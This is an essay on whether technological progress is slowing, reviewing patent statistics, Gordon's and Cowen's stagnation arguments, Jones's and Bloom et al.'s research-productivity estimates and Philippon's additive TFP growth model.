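Huebner's other evidence was the number of patents granted to US residents divided by the US population. This measure avoids subjective judgements of importance and leaves out people in poor countries. The rate peaked in 1916. Huebner argued that the series looked more like a bell curve than a rising exponential, although he noted an upswing in the 1990s.

More recent figures show that the peak has been passed. *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008), a table from the US Patent and Trademark Office, lists 43,892 utility patents, which cover inventions, granted in 1916. Subtracting the 3,767 grants to foreign residents leaves about 40,100, or 394 per million Americans. The true figure could be as high as 411, because the foreign total includes some design patents, which cover appearance. For later years, FRED's *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021), from the Federal Reserve Bank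 of St. Louis, counts utility patents whose first-named inventor lives in the United States.

| Year | Utility patents to US inventors | US population (millions) | Patents per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | about 40,100 | 102 | 394 |
| 1999 | 83,911 | 279 | 301 |
| 2012 | 121,026 | 314 | 386 |
| 2013 | 133,593 | 316 | 423 |
| 2019 | 167,115 | 328 | 509 |
| 2020 | 164,572 | 331 | 497 |

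The number of patents per person passed its 1916 level in 2013, and by 2019 it was at least 24% higher. Smart had claimed in 2005 that it was already back to 95% of its peak. That looks too high, since the 84,271 patents of 2004 come to about 288 per million people, or 73% of the 1916 rate. But his claim that the decline had reversed proved right within a decade.

The rate has since fallen again. *Knowledge and Technology Transfer*, from the US government's science and engineering statistics centre (NCSES), counts patents by owner rather than by inventor, which gives somewhat higher totals. American owners received 179,000 patents in 2019 and 152,000 in 2024, a fall of about 18% per head. If the two counts moved together, US inventors received roughly 417 patents per million people in 2024, barely above the 1916 level. Crouch (2025) reports in *The Surprising Headline of 2025* that the office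 granted about 325,800 utility patents to inventors of all nationalities in 2025, almost the same number as in 2024. IFI Claims, a company that sells patent data, reports in *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights* that American companies received 136,131.

These numbers depend on patent law and the patent office as well as on inventors. The office registered almost any application until 1836, when Congress required examiners to check whether an invention was new. It issued 599 patents that year before the law took effect on 4 July, and only 103 in the rest of the year. In 1979 the office granted 26% fewer patents than in 1978, although it received almost the same number of applications.

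Later legal changes mostly increased the number of patents. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium. In 1982 Congress created a single appeals court for patent cases, which upheld patents more often than earlier courts had. Over the next two decades, judges allowed many more patents on software and business methods. But in 2014 the Supreme Court made software patents harder to get.

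The recovery rules out Huebner's reading of the series as a single bell curve falling toward zero. It does not show that Americans are more inventive than they were in 1916, for the same reason that the earlier fall did not show they had become less inventive.

### Gordon and the great inventions

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, makes a separate case for a peak. He judges inventions by how much they changed output and daily life, not by their number, and concludes that those of the century after 1870 mattered far more than any since.

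In 1870 most American homes had no running water, no electricity and no heat except from a fire. By 1970 almost all had plumbing, electric light and central heating, and most families had a car, a telephone and a television. Gordon argues that many of these changes, such as replacing wells with piped water, could happen only once. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet and then stopped getting faster. Computers and the Internet transformed communication, entertainment and office work, but Gordon thinks they changed a much smaller part of life than the earlier inventions did.

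His estimates of total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the United States follow the same pattern:

| Period | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | about 0.5% |
| 1920–1970 | about 1.9% |
| 1970–1994 | about 0.6% |
| 1994–2004 | about 1.0% |
| 2004–2014 | about 0.4% |

At these rates, TFP grew by a factor of about 2.5 in the fifty years to 1970 and by a factor of only 1.3 in the next 44. Gordon attributes the faster growth in the decade after 1994 to computers and the Internet, and thinks most of that benefit is over. Unlike Huebner, he does not think progress is approaching a ceiling, and he expects it to continue at roughly the slower pace seen since 1970. He also expects ageing, inequality, government debt and weaker gains in education to hold back incomes, but those problems are separate from his argument about technology.

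Edison demonstrated his light bulb in 1879, and engineers built the first practical petrol engines around the same time, yet the table shows that TFP grew fastest after 1920. Manufacturers had to redesign their factories before electric motors could make them much more productive, and cars needed roads. Some of Gordon's critics therefore argue that slow productivity growth is weak evidence about the value of recent inventions. This argument gets weaker the longer the gains take to appear. Intel sold its first microprocessor in 1971, and more than forty years later TFP was growing at 0.4% a year.

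Official statistics surely leave out the value of free online services, as other critics say, but they also left out much of the value of clean water and of the fall in infant deaths. Such omissions can explain the slowdown only if the statistics leave out a larger share of benefits now than they did before 1970, and Gordon thinks they leave out a smaller share.

It is true that the great inventions could happen only once, but this does not show that later inventions will matter less. Every invention happens only once, including the steam engine, and electricity still came after it. Gordon therefore needs separate evidence that the next inventions will matter less. He examines the candidates he could see at the time, such as robots, 3D printing and driverless cars, and finds them less important than their predecessors, but a similar survey in 1870 might well have missed the electric grid.

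Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at the same university, replies that technology also gives science better instruments, such as telescopes and microscopes in the past and computers and gene sequencing now. Naked Capitalism's *The Prospects for Technology-Driven Growth* (2016) makes a related argument against growth sceptics in general, that returns can diminish within one framework and recover when scientists move to another. In pharmaceuticals, for example, the creation of the drug industry was the transforming step, and every drug since then has been an incremental gain by comparison. Both arguments show how growth could speed up again, but neither gives a reason to expect it at any particular time.

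### Cowen's temporary stagnation

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, accepts much of the same record but thinks the slowdown will end. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), he argued that the United States had grown rich on "low-hanging fruit": free land, a stock of powerful new technologies, and bright children who had never had the chance to go to school. In his view, the country had used up most of this by about 1973. His evidence included Huebner's curve. He also argued that the Internet had given people much enjoyment but created few jobs and little revenue.

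Cowen disagrees with Gordon about the future. He thinks easy gains come in batches and that a new general-purpose technology could start another one. In the book's subtitle, he predicts that America "will (eventually) feel better".

*The Future of Economic Growth*, a chapter of a Macmillan textbook by Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, gives one reason for this optimism. It treats the flow of new ideas as population × incentives × ideas per hour, so if researchers have half as many ideas per hour, twice as many researchers can make up the loss. The chapter estimates that the world has about six million scientists and engineers, 1.3 million of them in the United States. If a world of seven billion people had the same share of its population in research as the United States, it would have about 30 million, five times as many. The gain would be large but temporary, because the share can't keep rising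 forever.

Gordon and Cowen explain the same slow decades, so those decades can't be used to tell which of them is right about what comes next. Growth has since picked up somewhat. The National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026) reports that TFP in American businesses outside farming rose by nearly 8% between 2017 and 2024. That is about 1.1% a year, well above Gordon's figure for 2004–2014 but far below the 1.9% of 1920–1970.

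## The view that steady progress takes ever more researchers

Gordon and Cowen judge progress by its results, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones compared the results with the number of people working to produce them. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), he pointed out that the United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly a million by 1987, yet income per person was growing no faster. The leading theory of growth at the time implied that growth should have been about five times as fast.

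### From Romer's model to Jones's

That theory came from Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). Romer wanted to explain how companies that do research for profit could keep an economy growing. He assumed that a researcher raises technology by the same percentage whatever level it has already reached:

growth rate of A = α × S

This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0. Romer reasoned that an engineer today is no more talented than one a century ago but achieves more because he can use a hundred more years of knowledge. Romer acknowledged that he had assumed exponential growth rather than derived it. The assumption made the mathematics easier, and he saw nothing in recent history to suggest that research opportunities were running out.

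In Romer's model, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so a fixed number produces constant growth. A subsidy that permanently doubled the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate.

Jones kept the general approach but allowed β to be positive. Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate g_S and technology at a steady rate g_A. Then S^λ rises by λ × g_S a year, and A^(−β) falls by β × g_A a year. The growth rate of A is proportional to the product of the two terms, so it stays constant only if the rise and the fall cancel out:

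λ × g_S = β × g_A

which gives

g_A = λ × g_S / β

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology grows by about 1.4% a year if research effort grows by 4.3% a year. If research effort stops growing, technology follows one of the slow algebraic paths, and its growth rate falls toward zero.

Growth tends towards this rate over time. If technology grows faster than the formula implies, percentage gains get harder too quickly for new researchers to offset, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, the new researchers more than offset the added difficulty, and growth picks up. With λ = 1 and β = 3, a one-off doubling of the number of researchers therefore doubles the growth rate at first, but growth eventually returns to its old rate, with technology about 26% ahead of where it would have been.

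In his lecture slides *How I Work and Other Random Points*, Jones (2023) says that every theory of steady growth needs some quantity that grows in proportion to its own size. That quantity is the stock of ideas in Romer's model and the number of people in Jones's. His theory explains exponential growth in technology by assuming exponential growth in population, which is at least directly observable.

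The slides also cover a model by Samuel Kortum that gives β a concrete meaning. Researchers try out ideas at random, and an idea is useful only if it beats the best one so far. The chance that an idea's quality exceeds z is z^(−β), so excellent ideas are rare but not vanishingly so. The best of K ideas has a quality of about K^(1/β). At β = 3, researchers have to try eight times as many ideas in total to double the quality of the best one. If the total number of ideas tried grows at a steady rate, the best quality grows at that rate divided by β, as in Jones's formula when λ = 1.

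Kortum's result depends on how rare excellent ideas are. If their frequency falls exponentially with quality, the same search produces only linear growth. Jones shows that exponential growth can return if researchers combine existing ingredients, because N ingredients allow 2^N combinations. Theory alone therefore doesn't determine whether β is 0, 1 or 3.

### What Bloom and colleagues found

Research productivity, meaning growth divided by research effort, fell 41-fold in the US economy between the 1930s and the 2000s. If Romer's assumption were right, it would have stayed constant. The Depression does not explain the decline, since Bloom and colleagues also found an eightfold fall between the 1960s and the 2000s. Research productivity rose slightly from the 1980s to the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered, and then fell again.

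They also studied narrower fields, where they could measure improvement more directly. To measure research effort for Moore's law, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the pay of graduates. Doubling every two years means growing 35% a year with continuous compounding. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while this growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold. The fall ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending they counted for the industry as a whole.

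They compared the growth of American crop yields with spending on research to raise those yields. Research on corn breeding and genetic engineering rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while research productivity fell 52-fold. When research on protection against pests and weeds is included, the rise was about fivefold and research productivity fell 12-fold. Research productivity fell less for soybeans and wheat on both measures.

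Cotton was an exception. Its yields grew almost three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, while research, on the broader measure, rose by only about 70%. Research productivity therefore rose by 1.3% a year. Bloom and colleagues write in the abstract of their published paper that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look", which is not quite true of their own results.

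The crop data have some weaknesses. Nobody recorded how companies divided spending on crop protection between crops, so Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) averaged three indirect measures, as they explain in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*. Yields also depend on weather and on how much farmers spend on other inputs. And some research has aims other than higher yields. Herbicide-tolerant seeds, for example, mainly make weeding cheaper.

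For drugs, they counted the new molecular entities that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. These are drugs whose active compound is not a version of an earlier one. Research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Approvals per researcher fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving an overall fall of about fivefold. They acknowledge that the count gives a minor drug the same weight as a breakthrough.

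"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimated the years of life saved by lower death rates from cancer and heart disease, and compared them with the number of medical papers and clinical trials on each disease. Research productivity fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 25.3, depending on the disease and the measure of research. Such a wide range suggests that the exact numbers mean little. The number of papers is also a doubtful measure of effort, because researchers may now split the same amount of work into more papers.

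Finally, they looked at companies listed on the stock market, measuring the results of research by growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the companies, by around 10% a year on average. This is probably their weakest evidence, because companies often grow quickly when young and then slow down, and a company can lose sales because a competitor has better ideas. Either would lower measured research productivity even if ideas were as easy to find as ever.

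The table below lists the main published estimates. The last column gives β assuming that the pay of equally able graduates rose one percentage point a year faster than the average for all graduates.

| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β | β with faster pay growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
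| TFP of the semiconductor industry | 1975–2011 | −5.6% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| TFP of US agriculture, US research | 1970–2007 | −3.7% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Corn, breeding only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Cotton, breeding only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
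| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Listed companies, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

### Why chips have such a small β

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet β is about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy, because β measures how much harder research gets for a given improvement in technology, not how much harder it gets each year. When λ = 1, β equals the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology improves. For chips, 6.8% divided by 35% is about 0.2. For the economy, 5.1% divided by average TFP growth of about 1.65% is 3.1.

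The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. Each doubling made the next one about 14.4% harder, which compounds to a factor of about 18 over the whole period. Total factor productivity (TFP) in the whole economy doubled less than twice between the 1930s and the 2000s, but at β = 3.1 each doubling makes a given percentage gain almost nine times as hard.

Research on chips also grew unusually fast, perhaps because so many other industries use them. Bloom and colleagues suggest that this expansion may be why research productivity fell so steeply. More research sped up progress, which used up the easier improvements sooner. Research effort that grows by 6.8% a year can sustain growth of about 35% a year at β = 0.2, but only about 2.2% at β = 3.1. A steep fall in research productivity can therefore be a sign that a field is advancing quickly.

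Kurzweil's assumption that percentage gains never get harder is thus close to right for computing but far off for the economy as a whole.

Comparisons of β between fields are only rough, because β depends on the unit of progress. Halving the width of a transistor lets engineers fit about four times as many on a chip, so width shrinks at half the rate at which the number of transistors grows. Measuring progress by width instead of by number therefore raises β from 0.2 to about 0.4. Still, to get a β of 3 for chips, we would need a measure of chip quality that improved by only about 2% a year, which would leave out almost everything that made chips useful.

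All these estimates assume λ = 1. If λ = 0.75, β for the whole economy falls from 3.1 to about 2.4, and if λ = 0.5, it falls to about 1.8. But the ratio λ/β, which determines steady growth, falls only from 0.32 to 0.31 in the first case and to 0.28 in the second. We can therefore learn more from the economy-wide data about how much growth a rising number of researchers can sustain than about why that number needs to keep rising.

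### Percentage gains and absolute gains

Bloom and colleagues say they are really asking whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that this is a different question from the one in Bloom et al.'s title. In their example, the number of transistors on a chip was rising about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity therefore rose about 64,000-fold if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if an idea adds a fixed percentage.

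Both calculations are correct, since β for chips is between 0 and 1. The choice of unit therefore decides whether chip research got harder.

For the whole economy, where β is well above 1, research productivity fell whether gains are measured in absolute or percentage terms. TFP rose a little more than threefold between the 1930s and the 2000s while its percentage growth rate fell by a factor of 1.8, so its absolute gain each year rose by about 80%. Research effort rose 23-fold, so absolute gains per researcher fell roughly 13-fold. This fall is smaller than the 41-fold fall in percentage growth per researcher, but still very large.

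Disagreements about units can get mixed up with disagreements about research effort, as the example of American corn shows. Yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, which was 1.5% of the yield at the start and 1.0% at the end. An essay in an OECD book describes American agricultural research as roughly constant over those years. On that description, β is 1, and research got harder if progress is measured in percentages but not if it is measured in bushels.

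But Bloom and colleagues count only research on corn, which they find rose at least fivefold between 1969 and 2009. If the yearly gain in bushels was constant, the gain per researcher fell to a fifth or less. The main question is then whether improvements in corn come from research on corn alone or from agricultural research in general.

Guzey and colleagues also object that the paper uses inconsistent units. It uses percentages for chips and crops but years of life for disease, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years. They calculate that if it had used percentages for life expectancy too, output would have risen 2.2-fold and the number of researchers 4.2-fold, so research productivity would have fallen 1.9-fold. They prefer a logarithmic unit, in which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the one before, because the risk of death rises steeply with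 age. Measured that way, research productivity rose 1.2-fold.

The critics are right that figures in different units can't be compared. But using their logarithmic unit means assuming that later gains in life expectancy take more ideas, and then crediting researchers with those extra ideas. Results in that unit therefore can't rule out that saving another year of life has become harder.

They also complain that Bloom and colleagues choose whichever unit makes past progress look steady. The number of ideas per year is then constant by definition, and research productivity falls whenever the number of researchers rises. This complaint is fair for chips, where the paper assumes constant growth of 35% a year, but not for crops or the whole economy, where it uses observed growth rates. For cotton, progress sped up enough that measured research productivity rose.

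A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of percentage gains as the benchmark. One reason to use them is that Romer's model, which the paper tests, is about percentage growth. Another is that an extra $1,000 a year matters more to someone who earns $20,000 than to someone who earns $100,000, so percentages are closer to what people care about. But percentages are a poor measure of how inventive researchers are. Guzey and colleagues add that American TFP has not grown exponentially, an objection that Philippon developed into a theory.

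### Whether spending measures effort

Dividing research spending by the average pay of graduates may overstate the number of researchers in recent years. Far more people go to college now than in the 1930s, so the average graduate may be less able. If so, pay for graduates of the same ability has risen faster than average graduate pay.

Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated their calculations with pay that grew one percentage point a year faster. With this change, research effort in the whole economy rose about 11-fold instead of 23-fold, and research productivity fell by 4.1% a year instead of 5.1%. When they divided spending by GDP per person, the fall was 4.4% a year. These choices affect the size of β, but research productivity still declines under each of them.

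The number of full-time researchers in the United States has grown about as fast as the spending measure. American companies can also use foreign discoveries, so perhaps the count should include researchers abroad. Including foreign research would leave the decline about as large or make it larger, so it would not help Romer's model. Research has grown quickly in other countries too, and the number of researchers in OECD countries more than tripled after 1981.

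The blog Nintil raises a different possibility for chips, that some companies simply got worse at research. If the calculation uses only Intel's spending, research productivity falls 347-fold instead of 18-fold. But Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, by Bloom and colleagues' estimate, so its spending was bound to rise much faster than the industry's. Intel also moved into other work, and semiconductors fell from 75% of its patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues scaled every company's spending by the share of its patents in semiconductors, the industry-wide fall shrank to eightfold. Companies that got worse at research might explain part of that, but they would have to make up a large part of the industry.

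Research also takes time to raise productivity. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to dividing each year's growth by the number of researchers that year. They argue that research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity for many years before losing its value.

A delay between research and its results would not by itself create a false decline in research productivity. If research effort always grew by 4.3% a year and took 20 years to produce results, the effort behind each year's results would always be about 42% of that year's effort. Every estimate of research productivity would be too low by the same factor, so the trend would be unaffected. The delay affects the trend only if the growth rate of research effort changes. In Jones's figures, the number of American researchers grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 and by 2.1% a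 year between 2003 and 2018. Matching recent results with earlier research would therefore make the recent decline in research productivity steeper.

A more serious objection is that old solutions can stop working. When pests adapt to a resistant variety of wheat, breeders have to develop a new one just to keep yields where they are. This work is valuable, but it counts as research that produced nothing because yields don't rise. If it takes up a growing share of research, research productivity can fall even though breeders are as good as ever at finding new varieties. The same growth in yields would still require more research each year, as Jones's theory implies, but the reason would be the need to replace old solutions.

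### Research spread over more products

In the late 1990s Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto and Alwyn Young each tried to save the core of Romer's theory by proposing that as an economy grows, it makes more kinds of products, and research spreads out over them. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten on each, and every product improves by 2% a year. Later there are 10,000 researchers and 1,000 products. Each product still has ten researchers and improves by 2% a year, so average quality grows no faster than before. Research productivity for the whole economy has fallen tenfold, although it has not changed for any single product.

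This theory has very different implications from Jones's. A constant number of researchers per product can sustain exponential growth, so growth doesn't depend on an expanding population. A subsidy that permanently raises the share of people in research permanently raises the growth rate. But the theory requires the number of products to keep pace with the population. If the number of products grew more slowly, the number of researchers per product would rise and growth would accelerate, as in Romer's original model. Bloom and colleagues note that Peretto cites a large literature in which product variety and population grow together.

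Joonkyung Ha and Howitt tested the two theories against each other in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (2007). Jones's theory implies that TFP growth should slow when the number of researchers grows more slowly. In the product-variety theory, TFP growth depends on the share of the economy's output spent on research. Ha and Howitt found that the American research workforce had grown more slowly since the 1950s, but that TFP growth had no clear downward trend and the research share had stayed roughly stable. They concluded that the product-variety theory fitted the data better.

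Their test may have covered too short a period to detect the slowdown Jones predicts. With research effort growing by 4.3% a year and λ = 1, an economy takes about sixteen years to close half the gap between its current growth rate and its steady one. A gradual slowdown in research would therefore take decades to show up fully in TFP growth, which is also noisy. Growth was also weak after their study appeared. Gordon estimates that TFP grew only about 0.4% a year between 2004 and 2014, though the financial crisis may explain some of that.

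The studies of chips and crops were meant as a more direct test. Jones says he wrote the 2020 paper in response to Howitt, Peretto and Young, whose theory implies that if research on a single product rises 18-fold, that product should improve 18 times as fast. Research on chips did rise 18-fold, but chips did not improve 18 times as fast. This counts against the theory even though research on chips grew unusually quickly, because the prediction applies to each product regardless of what happens to the others.

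Some of the extra chip researchers may have gone into designing a wider range of products, since companies now make processors, memory and graphics chips. Intel's patents suggest that research did spread out in this way, but the eightfold fall remains after Bloom and colleagues adjust for it. Variety is a less plausible explanation for corn. Seed companies sell many varieties, but yields of the whole crop still rose much more slowly than research on it.

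Guzey and colleagues argue that such narrow studies show little about innovation in general. A study of mechanical gears or vacuum tubes would also have found diminishing returns, but would not have shown that transistors were about to replace them. In an interview with Cowen, Nicholas Bloom himself called it "pretty obvious" that individual areas slow down and said the question was whether enough new fields appear to offset the slowdown.

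Studies of single products can't test the theory that new fields replace old ones, but national productivity figures can, because they include gains from both. If new fields had fully made up for the exhaustion of old ones, research productivity for the whole economy would not have fallen 41-fold. The national decline could also reflect research spreading over more products, but the single-product studies are evidence against that explanation. This reasoning assumes that total factor productivity (TFP) is a reasonable measure of technology and that chips and a few crops are not too unusual.

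Both explanations could be partly right, with research spreading over more products and getting harder within each one. In that case, the economy-wide β of about 3 would overstate how much harder it has become to improve a typical product. The estimates for single products, which range from −0.9 for cotton to 7.2 for corn, vary too widely to show the size of the overstatement.

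## The view that technology grows by addition, not multiplication

Romer and Charles Jones both set out to explain steady percentage growth, and Bloom and colleagues used it as their benchmark. Philippon thinks growth was not steady in percentage terms. He argues that ideas add to the stock of knowledge but do not multiply it.

He compares two equations for the level of total factor productivity (TFP) that we should expect τ years from now, if its level today is A:

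exponential: A × (1 + g)^τ

additive: A + b × τ

Here g is a constant percentage and b a constant amount.

With American TFP set to 1 in 1947, Philippon estimates b, the yearly addition to TFP, at 0.0245 for the whole economy and 0.0276 for private business. At the whole-economy figure, TFP growth falls from about 2.5% a year to about 1% after sixty years, so the slowdown that Gordon and Cowen wanted to explain would need no special cause.

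Growth theorists often argue that progress multiplies because inventions help people make more inventions. Philippon replies that a microscope may lead to new drugs, but growth would be exponential only if the drugs then helped people build better microscopes, and so on. He thinks computing partly fits this pattern, but that the pattern is nearly impossible in services "short of a true AI revolution". In his 2023 revision, he adds that the textbook models get exponential growth by assuming that the number of possible new products rises in proportion to the number already invented. Without that assumption, the same models produce additive growth.

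### Testing the equations on forecasts

Both equations fit a few decades of past data well, so Philippon judges them by their forecasts. He fitted each one to American data for 1947–1983 and extended it to 2019. The straight line stayed close to actual TFP, while the exponential curve overshot actual TFP by a growing margin.

That result could depend on the choice of 1983, so he also made a new forecast every year, using only data up to that year. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error as a percentage of average TFP, for a trend estimate that gives the newest year a weight of 5%.

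| US data | Years ahead | Additive error | Exponential error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–2019 | 10 | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| 1947–2019 | 20 | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| 1890–2019 | 10 | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| 1890–2019 | 20 | 14.5% | 20.9% |

To test whether luck could explain why additive forecasts were more accurate on postwar data, Philippon simulated 5,000 economies in which TFP grew exponentially, by 1.36% a year with random variation. The additive forecasts were more accurate in about a quarter of them, but by as large a margin as in the real data in only about 2%. Among simulated economies that happened to slow down, that share was 4%.

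Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation if the true growth rate was constant, as it was in every simulated economy. But the simulation doesn't test the possibility that growth was exponential and its rate dropped around 1970, which would make exponential forecasts overshoot for years afterward.

Philippon ran the same comparison for 23 countries, and the exponential model's errors were on average 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's. In Taiwan, his most striking case, TFP rose about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, almost in a straight line. But Taiwan was adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, and growth of that kind slows as a country catches up. Philippon suggests that growth in such countries may be limited by how fast people put ideas to use rather than by how fast new ideas appear.

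The yearly gain has not been constant everywhere. Measured in units of American TFP in 1947, it changed as follows:

| | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Denmark | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Sweden | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Euro area | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Japan | 0.029 | 0.012 |

Philippon concludes that the euro area and Japan really slowed down, by more than the end of catching up would explain, while the United States did not. The distinction is useful because percentage growth rates make nearly every rich country seem to have slowed. His finding also means that b can fall by more than half within a generation.

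### The Bayesian comparison

Jones and colleagues, including Philippon, tested the two equations more formally on American data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942–1946. They let both trends drift by giving b and g each a small random shock every year. For each year, they calculated the probability that each model's forecast from ten years earlier gave to the actual level of TFP. A model's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities.

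They began with a 90% probability that growth was exponential. Under the usual rule, a lead of 3 in the summed score multiplies the odds by about 20. They considered this too sensitive, because noisy data can easily produce a lead of that size and neither model is exactly true, so they counted only a quarter of any lead. The additive model then needed a lead of about 9 to reach even odds, instead of about 2 under the usual rule.

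The additive trend still outperformed the exponential one. Its probability stayed near 10% until the 1970s, then rose close to 100%, with a short dip in the 2000s. The result held for forecasts 5 or 15 years ahead, when the size of the random shocks could change over time, and when the exponential trend was allowed two sudden breaks and the additive trend only one.

Data up to 1960 could not distinguish the additive model from the exponential one. Growth before the First World War was too slow for the two curves to diverge much, and the faster growth that began in the 1930s looked like the upward bend of an exponential. Robert Solow, whose 1957 paper was an early attempt to measure TFP, had data only for 1909–1949. Those years alone barely change the probability of either model, so his choice of an exponential was reasonable.

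A probability near 100% compares only two models, so it does not prove that the favoured one is right. Jones and colleagues say they could not reject some models with weaker convexity, meaning curves that bend upwards less than an exponential.

The additive model has also been tested against the predictions of professional forecasters, who have more reason than theorists to choose a realistic model. The test used ten-year productivity forecasts made between 1992 and 2022 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, along with forecasts by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, all converted into forecasts of total factor productivity (TFP). The survey forecasts matched the additive model with a probability close to 100%. So did the Council's, until its optimistic forecasts of 2017–2021. The additive model also predicted TFP better than the forecasters did, especially between 2010 and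 2020.

I think the forecasters' agreement is weak evidence, because ten years is too short to show whether they expected exponential or additive growth. From a starting rate of 1.2%, exponential growth adds 12.7% in ten years and additive growth adds 12%. The models differ more in how quickly their estimates of current growth fall when TFP is lower than expected. The agreement may therefore show only that forecasters had noticed the slowdown.

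The additive model gave better ten-year forecasts for all but one of the 23 countries in the data since 1950. Jones and colleagues name Ireland as the exception, but in their table of forecast errors it is Greece. They also found additive growth in South Korea and Taiwan. The result for China was unclear because its TFP stagnated until about 1980 and then rose quickly.

In February 2026, Jones and colleagues claimed strong evidence of additive growth "across countries and time periods". By July, they had narrowed this to strong evidence that growth in the United States is "conditionally additive". They now describe the international data and the professional forecasts as consistent with the additive model but not the exponential one. "Conditionally" means that, given the information available today, the expected next gain does not depend on how advanced technology already is. This definition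 allows b to change, as it clearly has.

### The breaks of 1650, 1830 and 1930

A single straight line can't describe the whole history of technology. Philippon tested the American series for sudden changes in the yearly gain and found one around 1933, which he attributes to the delayed effects of electricity and the internal combustion engine.

For earlier centuries, he estimated TFP from British income per person and joined the result to the American series at 1930. This method assumes that hours worked per person and capital's share of income stayed constant, assumptions he calls "heroic". The table sets TFP to 1 in 1930. The growth rates are calculated from his figures.

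| Period | TFP at start | Gain per year | Growth rate at start | Growth rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.3 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.21% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.5 | 0.0046 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 1.0 | 0.0418 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Percentage growth slows within each period, but each new period starts with faster growth than any before it. Over the 370 years, TFP rose about 16-fold, an average of 0.75% a year. A chart of these centuries would look more like an exponential curve, or something steeper, than a straight line.

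Some of the breaks are less certain than the table suggests. The yearly gain rises ninefold in 1930 partly because Philippon switches countries and measures at that point. In the American series alone, Jones and colleagues estimate that the gain rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950 (with TFP set to 1 in 1890), a 3.5-fold increase. The 1650 break came before the Industrial Revolution, and Philippon accepts that people may simply have worked longer hours, which would have raised income without any improvement in technology.

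The Roots of Progress finds the evidence for linear growth in recent decades convincing but calls the model incomplete, because it doesn't explain when breaks happen or how large they are. Philippon suggests that each year brings a chance of up to 1% that a new general-purpose technology, such as electricity, will start a new period, though three breaks are too few to establish how often they occur. The blog objects that Philippon keeps this chance constant, even though long-run growth has sped up, which implies that breaks should become larger and more frequent. It also asks why computers have not produced a break.

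Philippon's own version of this idea still produces exponential growth in the long run. The yearly gain after a break is proportional to the level of technology at the time, so more advanced economies make larger jumps. If the yearly chance of a break is 1% and the average jump is as large as the average of his three, then by my calculation, not his, the expected level of TFP, averaged over many possible histories, grows at a constant rate of roughly 1% a year. Growth in his full model is therefore additive over decades but exponential over many centuries, and the model's predictions for the distant future depend almost entirely on breaks that it does not explain.

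### What happens to living standards

If there are no more breaks, the percentage growth rate falls towards zero, as on any straight-line path. Income per person would still rise without limit, and investment would make each increase larger than the last.

Better technology makes machines more profitable, so companies buy more of them until the return falls back to the cost of capital. Workers then benefit from both the better technology and the extra machines. If capital receives a third of income, output per hour ends up proportional to TFP to the power 1.5. The table shows the result when TFP rises by 0.025 a year.

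| Year | TFP | Output per hour | Gain over the previous 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | |
| 40 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 80 | 3 | 5.2 | 2.4 |

Output per hour grows by an average of 2.6% a year in the first forty years and 1.5% a year in the next forty, although the second gain is larger in absolute terms. Someone who looks only at growth rates would therefore miss that each generation gets a bigger raise than the last.

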